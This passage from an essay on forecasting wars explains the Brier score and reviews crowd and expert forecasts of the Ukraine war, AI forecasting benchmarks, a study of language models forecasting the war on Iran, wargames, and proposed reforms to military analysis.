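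Suppose Sund then holds an exercise in which its crews find a way around new jamming within three weeks. If the forecaster had written beforehand that this result would be twice as likely for a country that could adapt in time as for one that could not, the third probability falls from one half to one third, and the probability of the main route falls from 24 to 16 percent. Writing the estimate down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

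Some observations would change many forecasts at once. Pruet and colleagues list several open technical questions, including how much AI will reduce the resources needed for a cyberattack and how the cost of running the best models will change. If that cost fell tenfold, Sund could afford to run many more copies of a good model, and Norland's larger data centres would probably matter less.

### The Brier score

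The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of

(*o* − *p*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives a quick victory a 95 percent chance scores 0.95², or 0.9025, if it fails. One who says 60 percent scores 0.36. Both leaned the wrong way, but the confident forecaster's penalty is two and a half times as large.

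The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is zero only when the forecaster reports the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70 percent but says 95 percent to sound authoritative should expect to score 0.0625 worse. The second part depends on how uncertain the event is, and skill can't remove it, so it makes little sense to compare the scores of two people who answered different questions.

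One war can't show who is the better forecaster. Suppose that attackers succeed in 80 percent of wars of a certain kind, and that one analyst always puts their chance of success at 80 percent while another always puts it at 30. In any single war, the worse analyst has a one in five chance of getting the better score. Over 20 independent wars, the worse analyst would do at least as well about 1 percent of the time, but few analysts will see 20 comparable wars.

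Forecasters can get more data by asking smaller questions with dates. For the imaginary blockade, they might ask whether fewer than ten merchant ships will reach Sund in the first 30 days, or whether Sund will hit a warship after the twentieth day. Other questions can be answered without a war, such as whether 30 of Norland's 40 drone squadrons will have trained with the new software by June 2027. The day after Russia's invasion, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's forecasts, opened a series called *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). It eventually had 116 questions, on subjects including troop movements, casualties and sanctions.

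However, a single surprise can affect dozens of 116 questions about one war, so the questions are not independent tests. Even if the correlation between them were only 0.1, the formula for experts who share errors would count them as about nine independent questions. Small questions can also leave out the outcome that matters. A forecaster might predict every ship movement correctly and still not know whether Sund's government would sign.

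Most estimates of an AI-enabled balance are also about a war that may never happen. If Norland never blockades Sund, nobody can score the forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional questions like these among the main open problems for AI forecasters. Readers can also easily misread such forecasts. A government's chance of winning if it chooses to attack may differ from its chance if an accident starts the war tomorrow, since it is more likely to attack when it has reason to expect success.

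### What crowds predicted about Ukraine

In 2010 the US government set up a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes how teams competed to find the best way to collect and combine probability estimates for world events. Philip Tetlock's team won, partly by identifying the people with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. The tournament showed that some people are reliably better than others at questions with deadlines up to about a year away, but it did not test whether they can foresee the result of a major war.

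The invasion of Ukraine was such a test for crowds of forecasters. Shortly before it began, Metaculus users gave Russia a median 79 percent chance of invading in 2022, according to *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*. A version of the forecast that gave more weight to users with better records was 65 percent. The simple median was closer to the truth, but one case is not a reason to ignore track records.

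The crowd was much worse at forecasting the fighting. *Ukraine Warcasting*, a blog post from 28 February 2022, reports that the Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall by 1 April had reached 90 percent on the first day. Two later posts on the same blog, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), followed the forecasts through March. Russia did not take Kyiv, and it took only Kherson and Mariupol of the six cities in the second question, so the answer to both questions was no.

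| Date in 2022 | Kyiv falls by 1 April | Brier score | At least three of six large cities fall by 1 June | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, highest value | 90% | 0.81 | | |
| 28 February | 69% | 0.48 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 14 March | 14% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 21 March | 2% | 0.0004 | 53% | 0.28 |

These forecasters were at first about as wrong as the experts, so scoring alone did not keep them from sharing the common view of Russian strength. They corrected their forecasts quickly for Kyiv, where the deadline was close and the news was clear, but much more slowly for the other cities. On 28 February, users of another site, Manifold, gave Russia a 54 percent chance of controlling Kyiv in early April. That was better than the Metaculus forecast, but Manifold's users had done worse on the invasion itself, giving it only a 36 percent chance ten days before it began.

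*Ukraine Warcasting* found a similar pattern among commentators. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but concluded that Putin would not invade. Richard Hanania, a political writer, had raised his estimate of the chance of an invasion to 95 percent just before it began, but expected Ukraine's forces to collapse as Afghanistan's had. Either man could have looked like an excellent forecaster to an editor who scored only the question he got right.

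### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast general questions about as well as the best people. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2024 superforecasters scored 0.096 on it, the general public 0.121 and the best language model without access to crowd forecasts 0.136 (lower is better). Superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

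The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute was comparing the AI systems with people who had last answered its questions two years earlier. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

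Live competitions avoid that problem and show much the same trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where zero means the two groups did equally well, the bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

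In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had claimed in 2025 that bots could not compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a month before the AI's win, when bots held five of the top ten places.

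A forecaster can match the best people without beating a prediction market. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by August 442 of them had scored worse than that price and none had clearly beaten it. Anyone with access to a busy market should probably start from its price, but most military questions, such as how fast a navy can repair its software, have no busy market.

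Little of this record is about who would win a war. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench includes questions generated from ACLED, a database of political violence. But predicting how many violent events a country will have next month is very different from predicting whether its army will collapse. Researchers can't fill the gap by testing models on past wars, because the training data includes how those wars ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this problem as its reason for doubting several claims that models match superforecasters.

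In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used the war on Iran to get around this. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave several language models news published before each moment, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The models reasoned well about economics. One answer, for example, described how insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping without Iran sinking every vessel. The models were less reliable about politics, and their early answers predicted that the war would stay contained.

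The models also gave inconsistent answers. On the eve of the war, they all treated American strikes as imminent, but two then gave a fairly high chance that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Forecasters can easily catch this kind of mistake by asking the same question in several ways and checking that the probabilities are compatible.

The study is better evidence of how models reason than of how accurate they are. Many of its questions ask whether something "could" happen without setting a threshold, and the researchers say they did not intend it as a benchmark. Some answers may also draw on later news. One answer for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Stronger models have since appeared, and a better test would give them precise questions at the start of the next war and publish their answers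 immediately.

### What wargames can estimate

A wargame can show what a clever opponent might try, which supplies would run out first and which part of a plan depends on luck. In a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the forces of an imaginary country in the Persian Gulf. He used simulated missiles and small boats to sink 16 American warships, which exposed a serious danger. The organisers refloated the ships and continued, but they gave up much of the game's value by restricting what he could do next.

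Planners can also refuse to play a war game at all. Brenner writes that in 1941 senior American officers refused to play one about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable to consider.

The share of games that one side wins is not the probability that it would win a war. If Norland wins 18 of 20 games against Sund, all 20 probably used the same assumptions about how often its missiles hit. If those assumptions are wrong, Norland might have won only five games with the correct ones. More games would make the 90 percent figure more stable but no more accurate. AI players could run a game thousands of times, which would make it even more tempting to treat the share of wins as a probability.

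RAND's games about the Baltic states and the Western games before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive show the danger of treating a game as a forecast. Renz supports using a wider range of scenarios to reveal overlooked problems, but doesn't expect this to make the outcome of Russia's next war predictable. For an AI-enabled balance, the most useful games would let the defender look for counters over several rounds. Exercises with real equipment would then test the most promising ones. The results could help estimate the probability that a defender adapts in time, which was the most uncertain guess in the example of Sund.

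### Would the proposed remedies help?

Cohen and O'Brien end their study of the Ukraine forecasts with five remedies. They want generalists, such as historians and military officers, to challenge the specialists. They also want governments to listen to other kinds of specialists, especially soldiers who have trained the army being assessed. Outsiders should record forecasts and confront analysts with their errors, but not blacklist them. Analysts should learn more history and have places to disagree without risking their careers.

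The first two might have helped in 2022, when the soldiers who had trained Ukrainians were among the optimists. But officers and trainers have also made large mistakes, as General Milley did about Kyiv and American trainers did about the Afghan army. Different backgrounds help only if people make different mistakes and someone compares their reasons.

The case for history and debate rests partly on older forecasts. Cohen and O'Brien find that writers before 1945, who had no think tanks and no single expert community, were often more cautious. In December 1903 a correspondent of The Times of London called the Russian and Japanese fleets evenly matched and expected seamanship and tactics to decide a war between them. The forecast was cautious but not especially accurate, since Japan went on to destroy the Russian fleet.

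Accountability seems the most promising remedy because it would show whether the others work. Cohen and O'Brien note that the analysts who made the worst mistakes about Ukraine remained prominent. If a ministry scored every estimate, it could compare teams with and without historians after a few hundred questions. Analysts might protect their scores by choosing easy questions or staying close to the majority, so someone else should choose the questions, and analysts should answer before seeing one another's estimates.

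Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) is the classic warning against expecting too much from such reforms. He argued that the evidence is often ambiguous and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Reforms also bring problems of their own, and Betts counted devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue against the majority) and planning for the worst case as mixed blessings. The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, gives a more recent example. In 2005 a US commission recommended new centres to bring analysts together, but Betts warned that these would reduce competition between them and create new barriers to sharing information.

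Renz quotes Betts's view that faith in better procedures is dangerous "if it abets overconfidence". She adds that many scholars had described the Soviet Union's weaknesses without predicting its collapse. Brenner gives another reason why surprises will continue. Governments, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. If a defender decides that an attack is too risky for the enemy to try, it may lower its guard and make the attack less risky.

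The war on Iran supports Betts, since US intelligence had raised the right doubts and the president attacked anyway. But Betts's argument casts more doubt on preventing surprise than on scoring forecasts. Although scoring can't prevent surprise, it can reveal overconfidence like that of the NATO officials Friedman tested.

### Which mistake costs more

*How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) argues that too much pessimism can be as big a problem as too much optimism. Many people, however, probably saw overestimating Russia as the safer mistake.

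The same forecasting error can harm one government much more than another. For example, suppose a country can spend 5 on its defences to prevent a loss of 100 if its neighbour would otherwise defeat it. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of defeat is above 5 percent. Now suppose an ally can send weapons that cost 10 and are worth 50 if the country under attack holds out, but nothing if it collapses. Sending them is worthwhile only if the country has more than a 20 percent chance of holding out.

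If the attacker's real chance of winning is 50 percent but analysts put it at 95 percent, the first government still makes the right decision. The second sends no weapons because it believes its friend has only a 5 percent chance, and it may lose a friend it could have saved. The weapons might also improve the friend's chance, so the forecaster should estimate it both with and without them.

Overestimating a rival's AI can waste money, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind may also consider a preventive attack. Underestimating it could leave power stations and warships running software that the rival can break into within hours. Analysts should report the probabilities they believe rather than quietly adjusting them to guard against these dangers, because different decisions call for caution in different directions. Each government can then weigh the estimate against the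 consequences of being wrong.
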